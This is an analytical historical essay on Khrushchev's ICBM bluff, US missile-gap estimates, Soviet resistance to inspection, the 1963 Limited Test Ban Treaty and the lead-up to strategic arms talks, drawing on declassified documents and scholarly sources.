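On 5 February 1959 Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs. According to an essay by two CIA analysts, which Bird and Bird reprint, two of their colleagues reviewed Soviet statements about missiles that June and accepted as fact that mass production had begun.

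Better evidence came in August 1960, when the first fully successful American reconnaissance satellite returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights of the U-2 spy plane combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing and had very few working ICBMs.

American intelligence agencies sharply lowered their estimates that September. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 ICBM launchers. In June the agencies had estimated 50 to 100, which a memorandum in the State Department's records had already called "probably too high". According to *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the CIA and the Air Force had forecast even more launchers for mid-1961 in their 1960 estimates,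 while the Army and Navy had forecast only 50.

| Who gave the figure, and when | Soviet ICBM launchers | Date the figure refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev, February 1959 | "Mass production", no launcher number | 1959 | Bird and Bird |
| US Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | Mid-1961 | *Briefing Notes* |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | Mid-1961 | *Briefing Notes* |
| US Air Force, 1960 | 200 | Mid-1961 | *Briefing Notes* |
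| Joint estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 | Mid-1961 | State Department |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | September 1961 | State Department |
| US Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | Mid-1961 | State Department |
| Later count | 4 | End of 1960 | Norris and Cochran |
| Later count | 30 | End of 1962 | Norris and Cochran |

The last two rows come closest to the actual numbers, but Norris and Cochran also relied mostly on American documents. Judging by their counts, even the September estimate may have been a little high. The low end of that estimate allowed for a token salvo from a few launchers, some at the Soviet test range.

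On 21 October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, made the American lead public in a speech to businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia. In the excerpts in Time's *Our Real Strength*, he described American forces, including 600 heavy bombers, but gave no count of Soviet missiles. He said that the United States could strike back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could deliver by striking first. He also hinted at how Washington knew it was ahead, saying that the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value, according to Realtime1960s' *Kennedy spokesman anyone who attacks U.S. will be destroyed*.

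### How the bluff worked

Khrushchev combined a real test with a vague claim about production, and Soviet secrecy kept anyone from checking the claim. American analysts therefore had to rely on inference. In the CIA's *NIE 11-5-59* (1959), they acknowledged that they had little positive intelligence on Soviet missiles and had given considerable weight to what they thought the Soviet military would require. An analyst who assumes that Moscow needs hundreds of missiles, and knows it can build them, will tend to forecast hundreds.

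By August 1960 US intelligence agencies still had not positively identified any operational launching sites. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* nevertheless included their forecasts of 200 launchers (the Army and Navy), 400 (the CIA's director) and 700 (the Air Force) by mid-1963. The Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that his colleagues were overestimating the force by ignoring it. He was right to object, but the Army's own forecast was also far too high.

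In its dissent of September 1961, the Air Force gave Moscow's "current aggressive foreign policy" as one of its four main reasons for believing in a larger Soviet missile force. On this reasoning, Khrushchev's threats were evidence that he had the missiles to back them up, so making threats could strengthen the bluff.

Some Americans also had motives for believing him. In a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, the journalist Fred Kaplan attributes the alarm partly to people who wanted larger military budgets, a tougher foreign policy or an issue to use against Eisenhower. The Air Force, which stood to gain the most from a missile race, gave the highest estimates throughout. Its analysts may have been sincere, since they had no photographs to check their estimates against until late in the period.

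The bluff was also only partly false. Khrushchev exaggerated the missiles that could reach America, but he could threaten its allies with weapons he had. In September 1961 the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO targets in Europe. That year Khrushchev told a New York Times columnist that Britain, France and Italy were figuratively hostages, a remark Bloomfield and colleagues cite.

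It is harder to judge whether Khrushchev knew how weak he was. In autumn 1958 he told an American visitor that the Soviet Union had kept up in the arms race and was in some ways ahead, according to the CIA (1960). He probably expected the visitor to repeat this in Washington, so it is poor evidence of what he believed. His note of December 1959 is better evidence, because in it he asked his own colleagues to cut the army on the strength of Soviet missiles. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) likewise describes Soviet leaders as "deeply impressed" by how far missiles had improved their position.

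Khrushchev could have believed that a few ICBMs were enough to deter an attack and still have lied about how many he had. The September estimate judged that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first missiles and to hurry a smaller one into service. If so, the bluff covered a weakness that he expected to last only a few years.

### What the bluff was meant to buy

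The main example is Berlin. American, British and French troops held the western part of the city, deep inside East Germany. On 10 November 1958 Khrushchev announced that the occupation had to end and that West Berlin should become a "free city". He set a six-month deadline and threatened to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany once it passed. His announcement of mass production came during this campaign.

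In *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy*, a RAND Corporation study, Horelick and Rush (1965) treat the missile claims as an attempt to deceive the West for political gain. They distinguish what Soviet leaders threatened to do from what they could have done. Their reading suggests that Khrushchev hoped Western governments would give way on Berlin if they thought a war over the city would lead to Soviet missile strikes on the United States.

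If that was his aim, he failed even while many Americans still believed in his missiles. NATO stayed united, and the first deadline passed without a treaty. When he renewed the pressure in 1961, Washington reinforced its Berlin garrison and called up about 150,000 reservists. This is evidence that a trailing power could not easily move the leading power off a position it valued, even when its claims of strength were believed. Without the bluff, though, the West might have taken even less notice of his demands, so Berlin doesn't show that the bluff was worthless.

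The link between the missiles and Berlin is still an inference, though a reasonable one, based on timing, public threats and the difference between Soviet claims and Soviet forces. Horelick and Rush wrote in 1965, long before Soviet archives began to open. In the Cold War International History Project (1994), the historian William Burr quotes an official Pentagon history on how analysts of Soviet military policy had to rely on "inferences drawn by long chains of logic". In the same issue, David Holloway reports that the archives most important for the history of the Soviet nuclear project were still closed. A record of Khrushchev discussing missile claims with his colleagues as a way to win in Berlin would be much stronger evidence.

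American motives are better documented. Gilpatric recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that his speech had two purposes, one concerning Soviet pressure on Berlin and the other the NATO allies. He also said, in an interview published by the Boston broadcaster WGBH, that after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, the administration did not want Khrushchev to think it felt weak.

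Nine days after Gilpatric's speech, the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the largest it had tested. Moscow had been preparing the test since at least September, so it was not a reply to the speech. But Bloomfield and colleagues see the test series as an attempt to compensate psychologically for the shortage of missiles with a few enormous warheads.

### Why a bluff gets in the way of inspection

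Inspections or aerial photographs of Soviet missile bases would have shown that Moscow had almost none of the ICBMs Khrushchev claimed. The bluff therefore gave Moscow another reason to refuse the verification that Washington demanded in any agreement on strategic weapons. Any state that has overstated its capabilities, in missiles or in AI, has the same reason to refuse.

Bloomfield and colleagues argued in 1965 that Moscow did not expect a major war soon and so could plan for the political effect of its weapons, relying on prototypes instead of large numbers. That policy required secrecy, but the West wanted to look inside the Soviet Union as a condition of arms control.

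Soviet offers fit this argument fairly well. In June 1957 Moscow proposed a pause in nuclear tests, with international control posts on Soviet territory. In November 1958 it pressed for ground posts in Central Europe to guard against surprise attack. Neither arrangement was designed to count Soviet ICBMs. Moscow's plans for general and complete disarmament also would not have let inspectors verify the weapons each side still held, which was the kind of check most likely to expose a bluff.

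The timing fits the argument less well. In late 1956, months before it tested an ICBM, Moscow began to retreat from the inspection it had accepted in 1955 and early 1956. Its wider dislike of foreign inspectors went back even further. Defenders of the argument could reply that Soviet leaders already planned to exploit missiles politically, since Bird and Bird date the misleading claims from January 1957.

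Moscow's behavior after the bluff was exposed is a better test. If the bluff had been the main reason for refusing inspection, Moscow should have become more flexible once Gilpatric said publicly that the United States was ahead. But its disarmament plan of March 1962 still offered inspection only of the weapons being destroyed.

Moscow could still have needed to hide where its missiles were after the bluff ended. According to the September estimate, the new ICBM sites were "soft" (unprotected against blast), and pairs of launchers stood only three or four nautical miles apart. Satellites were beginning to find these sites, but Soviet leaders may not have known how much the Americans could see.

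The bluff was therefore probably a secondary reason to refuse inspection between 1957 and 1961. Bloomfield and colleagues had no Soviet documents on the point and called their own evidence circumstantial.

### Did believed parity help arms control?

An American government that thought it was losing its lead might have become keener to negotiate, and there is some sign that this happened. Eisenhower stopped U-2 flights over the Soviet Union for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, which helped the bluff to last. Bird and Bird attribute the pause partly to officials who saw a chance for arms control and partly to Soviet protests.

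But Washington responded to its fear mainly by building more weapons. The bluff may even have reduced Moscow's interest in limits. Bloomfield and colleagues think Soviet leaders saw some value in agreements that would cut back Western advantages, but the appearance of superiority probably made such agreements seem less urgent. When that appearance faded after 1960, Bloomfield and colleagues expected Moscow to try to restore its position before negotiating seriously.

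A nuclear test ban was easier to reconcile with the bluff because it did not require anyone to count missiles. Bloomfield and colleagues attribute Soviet interest in a moratorium in 1958 to Moscow's confidence that it was ahead in important areas and that a pause would keep the United States from improving its weapons. This gives some support to the idea that confidence can make a state more willing to accept limits. But the Soviet lead in heavy rockets was real in 1958, so the episode does not show whether a bluff alone could have the same effect.

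### What it cost

After Sputnik, the United States began or accelerated about a dozen strategic attack programmes at once, according to Bird and Bird. Norris and Cochran's figures show the results, and the American leads below are the differences between their American and Soviet figures.

| End of year | US lead in ICBMs | US lead in ICBMs and submarine missiles | US lead in all strategic launchers | US lead in strategic warheads |
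|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 8 | 10 | 1,421 | 2,773 |
| 1962 | 173 | 245 | 1,418 | 2,970 |
| 1966 | 671 | 1,153 | 1,569 | 4,086 |

The United States and the Soviet Union had nearly equal numbers of missiles at the end of 1960, but six years later the United States had more than 1,100 more. Its lead in all strategic launchers grew much less, because it was retiring bombers as it built missiles. The ratio of American to Soviet launchers fell from about eleven to one to less than four to one. But the newer American force was harder to destroy, since much of it was in submarines or hardened silos.

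Khrushchev's boasts explain only part of this. The Soviet ICBM test and Sputnik would have alarmed Americans even if he had said nothing more, and the Gaither committee issued its warning fifteen months before he claimed mass production. Bird and Bird list Soviet deception as one of several causes of the missile gap, along with Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence, biased analysis and the real success of the tests.

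The United States also kept building after it knew it was ahead. In the speech that announced American superiority, Gilpatric said that the government had sped up deliveries of Polaris submarines and enlarged its capacity to produce Minuteman, a new ICBM. He argued that the United States needed forces that could survive an attack and that Soviet forces were likely to improve. About four fifths of the ICBMs that the United States added between 1960 and 1966 entered service after 1962.

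That is a strong objection, but weapons take years to build, and a government that starts a programme out of fear may find other reasons to continue it. Bloomfield and colleagues describe Minuteman as the product of the American effort after Sputnik. They conclude that Soviet secrecy was "somewhat counterproductive" because it led Washington to close gaps that did not exist. That seems fair, since the claims and the secrecy helped start and speed up the American build-up, but no available figure separates their effect from that of the real Soviet tests, the rivalry between the American services and the wish for safer forces.

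Bloomfield and colleagues think that the growth of the Minuteman force and the publication of American estimates, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff, probably helped lead him to put missiles in Cuba in 1962. He already had many medium-range missiles, which could reach the United States from there, while the ICBMs he had claimed in 1959 were still years away.

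## Why Moscow signed the 1963 test ban while behind

The Soviet, American and British foreign ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in Moscow nine months after the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles from Cuba. The Soviet Union was far behind in strategic weapons, and its leaders knew it. The treaty therefore refutes the strong form of the parity-first view, that a trailing power signs nothing with the leader until it has caught up. The weak form may still be true, since Moscow may have signed only because the treaty left it free to catch up.

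### What the treaty banned and what it left free

The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, according to the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. Governments could still test underground if no radioactive debris crossed their borders. They could also produce and deploy as many warheads as they liked, and build missiles to carry them. Underground testing continued for three more decades, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

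By Norris and Cochran's count, the United States led by about seven to one in both strategic launchers and strategic warheads at the end of 1962. Four years later it still had more than five times as many warheads, so Moscow was almost certainly far behind in August 1963.

The two countries were much closer in the number of nuclear tests. The National Security Archive (2013), a research institute in Washington, counts 331 American and 221 Soviet tests before the signing. It calls them all atmospheric, but the totals probably include underground tests.

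### The quarrel over inspections

Moscow had called for a test ban since 1955. At the end of March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests, it announced that it would stop testing. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), scientists from both sides met in Geneva that summer and concluded that 170 control posts could detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons. The scientists left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor needed an on-site inspection.

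Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year if Moscow did the same. All three nuclear powers hurried through some last tests, and negotiations for a permanent ban opened on 31 October 1958. The moratorium lasted until September 1961.

The hardest problem was telling a small underground explosion from an earthquake. In January 1959 the Americans announced that new data showed this was much harder than the Geneva scientists had thought, so a ban would need more inspections. The Soviet delegates rightly objected. US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but their work was so secret that several years passed before anyone found the error.

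Moscow at first wanted a veto over inspections. In May 1959 Khrushchev suggested replacing it with a fixed number of visits a year, and by the spring of 1960 the two sides had come close to a treaty. They still had to settle the number of visits and the length of a moratorium on small underground tests. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Paris summit, which might have settled both points, collapsed.

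Khrushchev broke the testing moratorium on 1 September 1961, during the Berlin crisis and under pressure from his own military. Kennedy resumed underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the next spring. Together the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

In late 1961 Moscow also withdrew its consent to inspections. It accepted them again on 19 December 1962, when Khrushchev offered two or three a year. Washington had earlier wanted 20, enough to visit a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory (implying about 100 a year). It now asked for eight to ten, and in April 1963 for seven. Kennedy was privately willing to consider six or even five.

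To see how much the difference mattered, suppose inspectors chose at random among 100 unidentified tremors, ten of which were secret tests.

| Inspections a year | Who proposed the number | Chance of visiting one particular secret test | Chance of visiting at least one of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Soviet Union, December 1962 | 3% | 27% |
| 7 | Western powers, April 1963 | 7% | 53% |
| 10 | United States, January 1963 (top of its range) | 10% | 67% |
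| 20 | United States, early 1960s | 20% | 90% |

Real inspectors would have done better, because they could have used intelligence to pick the most suspicious tremors. The chances also depend on the number of natural earthquakes. If there had been only 50 tremors, ten of them tests, three visits would have found a test about half the time, nearly as often as seven visits among 100 tremors. Because the Americans overestimated the number of earthquakes, the two sides' positions may have looked further apart than they were.

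Western governments also feared that a weak control system would lower the standard for every later nuclear agreement, according to ADST (2016), an American collection of interviews with diplomats. Khrushchev suspected that the inspectors would be spies.

### From the missile crisis to the signing

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 did not bring immediate Soviet concessions on a test ban. On the day Khrushchev announced that the missiles would leave Cuba, Moscow described the two sides' positions as "close", but Bloomfield and colleagues find no dramatic change in Soviet proposals that autumn. Moscow offered inspections in December, talks in New York failed in January, and at the end of April a Soviet negotiator in Geneva called the debate a "sheer waste of time".

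Private contacts were going better. On 5 April Moscow accepted an American proposal for a direct communications link between the two capitals, dropping its earlier condition that the link wait for general disarmament. The governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June. The agreement was a pure rule of conduct, since it gave leaders a fast and reliable way to communicate in a crisis but limited no weapons.

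In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June, Kennedy announced that high-level talks on a test ban would soon open in Moscow. He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The promise restricted the United States little at first. According to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, he made it partly because officials expected a new Soviet series of atmospheric tests soon, while the United States would not be ready for its own until the summer of 1964.

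Khrushchev called Kennedy's June 1963 speech at American University the best by any president since Roosevelt. On 2 July, in East Berlin, he offered a ban that left out underground tests, and blamed the West for demanding large-scale inspection of Soviet territory. The year before, he would accept such a ban only with a moratorium on underground tests, which the West refused because nobody would have checked it. He now dropped the moratorium but asked for a nonaggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact to go with the treaty.

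The talks opened on 15 July with Averell Harriman, an American under secretary of state, and Lord Hailsham for Britain. Khrushchev immediately withdrew his offer of two or three inspections and said he would allow none, as Harriman reported in a telegram summarized in the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Harriman and Hailsham replied that they preferred a complete ban but would accept a limited one without inspection. Khrushchev did not press for the nonaggression pact. The delegates initialled the treaty on 25 July, and the ministers signed it on 5 August.

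### Why Khrushchev accepted it

**The treaty needed no inspectors.** Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His account is much better evidence of why Moscow resisted inspection than the Soviet speeches about sovereignty, since he had nothing to gain by admitting weakness. It supports the argument that a trailing power resists inspection to hide how far behind it is, though it doesn't explain why he had offered a few inspections seven months before the treaty. Perhaps he thought three visits to earthquake sites would reveal little about his missiles.

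Khrushchev probably wouldn't have signed a treaty that required inspectors, but their absence can't explain why he signed in 1963. Washington had raised the idea of a limited ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and atmospheric tests were the easiest kind to detect from outside the country. Burr and Montford find that Khrushchev rejected such a ban outright until the late spring of 1963.

**The treaty let Moscow catch up in missiles.** The Soviet ICBM force grew about elevenfold in the four years after 1962, and the treaty did not slow that growth. In early 1964 Moscow rejected an American proposal to freeze the number of missiles and bombers. Accepting the test ban but rejecting the freeze fits the weak form of the parity-first view well, although it does not show that Khrushchev was thinking about future missiles when he signed the treaty.

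**The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev.** Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission at the time, traces the growth of trust between them to the crisis's peaceful end, according to a summary of his book *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the Test Ban*. Fear explains the hotline better than it explains the treaty, because a ban on atmospheric tests would not have made another confrontation much less dangerous.

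The Cuban missile crisis may have mattered more because it closed off an alternative. Bloomfield and colleagues think Soviet leaders could deal with their inferiority in three ways: pay for an arms race against a richer opponent, seek better relations and limited agreements, or improve the balance quickly by moving existing missiles to Cuba. They tried Cuba first, and when that failed, Khrushchev chose better relations. Soviet interest in arms control then reached its highest point of the decade, while Moscow expected to stay behind.

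That finding supports the pressure view over the parity-first view. But Bloomfield and colleagues inferred it from Soviet conduct, since they wrote in 1965 without access to Soviet records. Moscow had also moved towards a limited ban in August 1962, before the Cuban missile crisis began, so the crisis can't be the whole explanation.

**Fallout had made testing unpopular.** In 1954, an American test in the Pacific, about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exposed the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radioactive dust, which probably contributed to one man's death. The three nuclear powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, and protests grew around the world. Eisenhower complained in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers".

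Public pressure influenced Washington more than Moscow. After 1963, Soviet underground tests repeatedly leaked radioactive material across the border. The National Security Archive finds that Moscow spent little on preventing leaks because public opinion was not a major problem for it. Khrushchev may still have valued the credit a test ban would bring him in Asia and Africa.

**Khrushchev wanted to isolate China.** Soviet and Chinese communists were holding bitter talks in Moscow while Harriman was there. On 18 July Harriman cabled that this quarrel was Khrushchev's main concern, and that he hoped to leave China as the only nation refusing a popular treaty. China later denounced the treaty.

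Harriman had met Khrushchev three days earlier, so his view deserves some weight, but he called it a theory he was only beginning to piece together. Khrushchev showed less interest in stopping the Chinese bomb than in winning the argument. Khrushchev did not respond when Harriman hinted at joint action against China's nuclear programme, and said the Chinese would be more restrained once they had nuclear weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues rank pressure from China below the strategic balance, the economy and the political openings in the West.

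**The arms race was expensive.** Soviet military spending rose by about 40 percent between 1957 and 1962, while economic growth slowed. In February 1963 Khrushchev asked voters for more time to provide consumer goods, because defence took "enormous funds". But a limited test ban saved little directly, since underground tests cost more than atmospheric ones. Avoiding a race in missile defence, which would have needed many more atmospheric tests, would have saved more. Military costs were also a strain in 1961 and 1962, yet Moscow raised military spending and took a harder line in negotiations. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that economic motives alone could not decide Soviet policy, and I agree.

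Soviet politics may explain why Khrushchev changed his position in the spring. Frol Kozlov, a senior party leader who seems to have opposed concessions to the West, fell seriously ill in April 1963, and official slogans softened at about the same time. Only timing links these events to Khrushchev's change, but they fit it better than the missile crisis, which had ended six months earlier.

### Was the treaty peripheral?

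Pilat considers the test ban peripheral to the strategic relationship, and there is a good case for that view. Bloomfield and colleagues, who take such agreements more seriously, also place them on the "fringes" of the disarmament problem. They judge that the treaty did not upset the existing balance or either side's plans for strategic research.

The treaty did restrict some weapons development. Neither side could test missile-defence warheads in the atmosphere, where they would have to work, or easily test very large bombs underground. If American officials were right that Moscow was preparing another atmospheric series, Khrushchev gave up tests he wanted. But he had just completed two years of heavy testing, and his government said in August 1963 that it had what it needed to maintain its defences. He therefore gave up much less than he would have by stopping before those tests.

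Supporters of the weak form could also argue that Moscow was not behind in the capability the treaty covered. It led in very large warheads, while the United States led in smaller and lighter ones. Soviet leaders said that any advantage from the ban went to their side. If parity is judged by warhead design, the two countries may have been close enough for each to believe it was giving up no more than the other.

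### Which side's weapons programme did it hurt more?

American officials disagreed. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued that the United States could "achieve or maintain superiority" in all areas of nuclear weapons only by testing in every environment, which suggests they did not think it already led in all of them. The physicist Edward Teller, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, also supported continued testing and attacked the treaty.

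Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, thought the United States would face more risk without a test ban than with one. In 1958, the physicist Hans Bethe had chaired an official study of a complete ban, and his group expected the United States to be ahead in nearly all weight classes by the end of that year. Bethe also told the State Department that American scientists understood the inner workings of their weapons better, which would help them keep improving weapons during a long moratorium.

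These witnesses had positions to defend, since the Chiefs wanted to keep testing and Bethe wanted a ban. On 9 July 1963 Kennedy privately discussed the Chiefs' opposition with McNamara and the Chiefs' chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, in a recorded meeting described by the Acronym Institute (2007). By 12 August the Chiefs supported the treaty but noted their concerns, according to the State Department's *August 1963*. Their support depended on the government continuing nuclear testing and improving its ability to detect Soviet tests. Their shift suggests they thought the limited ban would do only modest harm as long as underground testing continued. The Senate approved the treaty 80 to 19.

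According to the August memorandum, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, had apparently told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States was ahead in tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons and that the Soviet Union could catch up by accepting a ban on atmospheric tests. The two countries might also have a tacit understanding that the United States would limit its underground tests unless Moscow overdid its own. The records behind the memorandum conflicted on whether Thompson had offered this understanding or only might offer it.

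Rusk and Thompson were promoting the treaty, so their remarks are poor evidence of its technical effects. But the remarks do show that American diplomats expected a trailing power to want room to catch up, and presented the ban as a way to get it. If Dobrynin did hear of a tacit limit on underground tests, the American programme that followed would have disappointed Moscow. The United States resumed underground testing almost at once, yet Soviet media held back criticism until October.

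Neither side seems to have lost much on balance by signing the treaty, so the treaty is weak evidence of how a trailing power responds to a limit that would set it back.

### The limits Moscow offered but did not get

Khrushchev's offer of December 1962 is a better test of the weak form than the treaty itself. He proposed to end all nuclear tests, including underground ones, when the United States was ahead in most kinds of warhead, and he was prepared to admit a few foreign inspectors to get a ban. A complete ban would have been a capability limit on warhead development, because it would have made it very hard for Moscow to prove new designs and catch up.

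Khrushchev may have expected Washington to refuse three inspections, since it had always asked for more. But he had accepted the same number in 1960, and the two sides were at most seven inspections apart. If Kennedy had agreed to three, Khrushchev would have had to sign or back out in public. Defenders of the weak form of the claim can answer that Moscow cared about catching up in missiles, which a complete test ban would not have limited. This is reasonable, but it narrows their claim from all capability limits to limits on the weapons the trailing power most wants to build.

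In *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty*, Mastny (2008) asks whether the treaty was a missed opportunity for détente, a lasting relaxation of tension. Khrushchev wanted to go further than a test ban. Besides the nonaggression pact, he proposed to Harriman that both sides freeze their military budgets at 1963 levels and limit their forces in Germany. Burr and Montford say that Harriman and Hailsham gave only verbal support to his wider agenda and concentrated on the test ban.

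In April 1964 Washington, London and Moscow each pledged to cut back production of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. Moscow made its pledge while it was behind in production. The pledges were voluntary, however, with no inspection or formal obligation.

The budget freeze could have restrained Moscow more, because it would have required a poorer country to hold its spending steady while still building missiles. But the published Soviet budget left out part of military spending, and Khrushchev offered no way to check the part it included. He could have kept to a freeze on paper while continuing to build missiles.

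## What brought Moscow to strategic arms talks, 1964 to 1972

Less than six months after the test ban, Washington proposed limits on missiles and bombers. Moscow refused, but in June 1968 it agreed to negotiate such limits, and in 1972 it signed two agreements that included some. By 1968 the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in ICBMs, as the parity-first view requires. But the United States was also preparing to build a missile defence. Under the pressure view, such a threat should make a trailing power negotiate. Choosing between the two views depends on exactly what Moscow had refused and what changed before it agreed to negotiate.

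### The American freeze proposal of 1964

On 21 January 1964, President Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union explore a verified freeze on the numbers and characteristics of their strategic vehicles. In a public statement the same month, he said the freeze should cover planes as well as missiles, and defensive as well as offensive weapons.

The fullest account of Johnson's freeze offer is an official history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), which prepared American positions for arms talks. The agency's staff relied on its own files, so the history gives the agency's side of many disputes with the Pentagon. According to the history, Johnson made the offer before officials had agreed on its terms. They disagreed about how much to rely on inspectors and never settled how the freeze would treat ABMs or how many missiles each side could still produce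 and test. They did agree to protect the multilateral force, a planned NATO nuclear fleet with crews from several countries.

They also expected the negotiations to take three or four years. The American ICBM force was growing quickly in 1964 and levelled off at 1,054 in 1967. On that timetable, the freeze would have taken effect at about the time the United States finished building, so Washington would have given up little.

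A freeze in 1964 would have left Moscow far behind the United States. The American lead in strategic launchers fell from about seven to one at the end of 1962 to a little under four to one at the end of 1966, so the freeze would probably have fixed the ratio somewhere in between. The limit on weapon characteristics might have hurt Moscow as much as the limit on numbers. The SS-11, the small ICBM that made up much of the later Soviet force, entered service only in 1966, and a strict freeze would have left Moscow with its older missiles.

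Soviet delegates gave other reasons for refusing. They complained that the freeze allowed the NATO fleet, and they asked why it left out tactical missiles. In July a British minister told Parliament that there had been no progress because the Russians would not accept the proposal (Hansard, 1964). In August the Americans presented a verification plan that dropped an old demand to count existing weapons, but Moscow still objected to the amount of inspection. Its delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, hinted privately that something might be possible without inspectors, but he made no counter-proposal.

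The agency's historians conclude that Moscow would not accept measures that preserved American nuclear superiority. Soviet officials came closer to admitting this when they rejected a companion proposal to stop producing uranium and plutonium for bombs. They said that inspection might reveal the size of their stockpile and endanger their security. Their objection supports the argument that a trailing power avoids inspection to hide its weakness, since the Soviet stockpile was much smaller than the American one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned that the gap would narrow after 1965 and that a halt in production might then no longer benefit the United States.

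The parity-first view predicts the refusal of 1964, but so does the terms view, because the freeze would have locked in a large gap. Washington did not offer an equal ceiling. The agency failed to win approval to offer a 30 percent cut in delivery vehicles, though cutting both sides by the same percentage would also have kept the ratio the same. When Johnson renewed the freeze proposal in 1966, he added that progress could lead to significant reductions, but he did not say to what level (American Presidency Project).

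### The Soviet build-up

The middle two rows of this table are the Pentagon's public counts, and the others are Norris and Cochran's.

| Date | Soviet ICBMs | American ICBMs | Soviet force as a share of the American |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1962 | 30 | 203 | 15% |
| End of 1966 | 333 | 1,004 | 33% |
| October 1967 | 720 | 1,054 | 68% |
| September 1968 | 896 | 1,054 | 85% |
| End of 1969 | 1,053 | 1,054 | 100% |
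| End of 1972 | 1,547 | 1,054 | 147% |

The Soviet missile force grew fastest in 1967, while Johnson was asking for talks. American analysts had overestimated it during the missile-gap years and now underestimated it. McNamara noted in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* that Moscow was deploying SS-11 launchers about 20 percent faster than its previous maximum rate. He raised the forecast for the American fiscal year 1968 from 514–582 operational launchers to 600–700. The Soviet force had passed 700 by October 1967.

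The United States stopped adding ICBMs but kept improving them. In another draft memorandum to Johnson, McNamara planned a new missile, Minuteman III, with three warheads that could each strike a different target. Such warheads are called MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). Wilson (2024) explains in *Preponderance Lost* that they were meant to overwhelm any missile defence the Soviets built. Since a missile with three warheads still needs only one launcher, the United States could greatly increase its warheads without changing the numbers in the table.

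### Johnson asks for talks, 1967

In November 1966 McNamara announced that the Soviet Union was beginning to deploy ABMs. Johnson came under pressure to build an American system. In December the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, indicated that Moscow was interested in limiting offensive and defensive weapons. He confirmed this in January, but wanted to link these limits closely to general and complete disarmament.

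In a letter to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on 21 January, Johnson warned that Soviet ABMs would push the United States to build its own and to add offensive missiles, which would lead Moscow to build more. He proposed talks on a stable balance that each side would verify as far as possible by its own means. An accompanying American statement accepted Moscow's condition that the talks also cover offensive weapons.

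At a press conference in London on 9 February, Kosygin said that a missile defence system prevented deaths and was not a cause of the arms race. According to the State Department, he replied at the end of the month that Moscow was "prepared to continue the exchange of views", but he set no date.

The next day Foreign Minister Gromyko explained Soviet reasons more fully in an oral statement to the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson. He accused Washington of using "stability" as an excuse to preserve the existing strategic situation. He argued that in this situation one side had to strengthen its defences because the other was piling up missiles, and the other then took those defences as a reason to build still more. He wanted equal security for both sides, with strictly limited numbers of offensive weapons.

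This is strong evidence that Soviet leaders feared locking in the gap, because Gromyko said it privately and in answer to an actual invitation. It doesn't show that they were determined to build up to the American level first. He was asking for low, equal numbers, much as he had in 1962, which Moscow could have reached without building more missiles, though he could be fairly sure that Washington would refuse.

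American officials knew he had a point. When Johnson's senior advisers met on 14 March, Adrian Fisher, the deputy head of the arms control agency, said an immediate freeze would leave the United States with a clear lead in ICBMs and the Soviet Union ahead in medium-range missiles and ABMs. The advisers couldn't agree on terms but decided to ask for talks anyway, and Secretary of State Rusk told Thompson to assure the Soviets that Washington did not want to "freeze an advantage to one or the other side". The United States would rely on its own means of verification. Rusk also told Thompson privately that even a short discussion of one Soviet air-defence network, which some Americans suspected was an ABM system, might make an American ABM system unnecessary.

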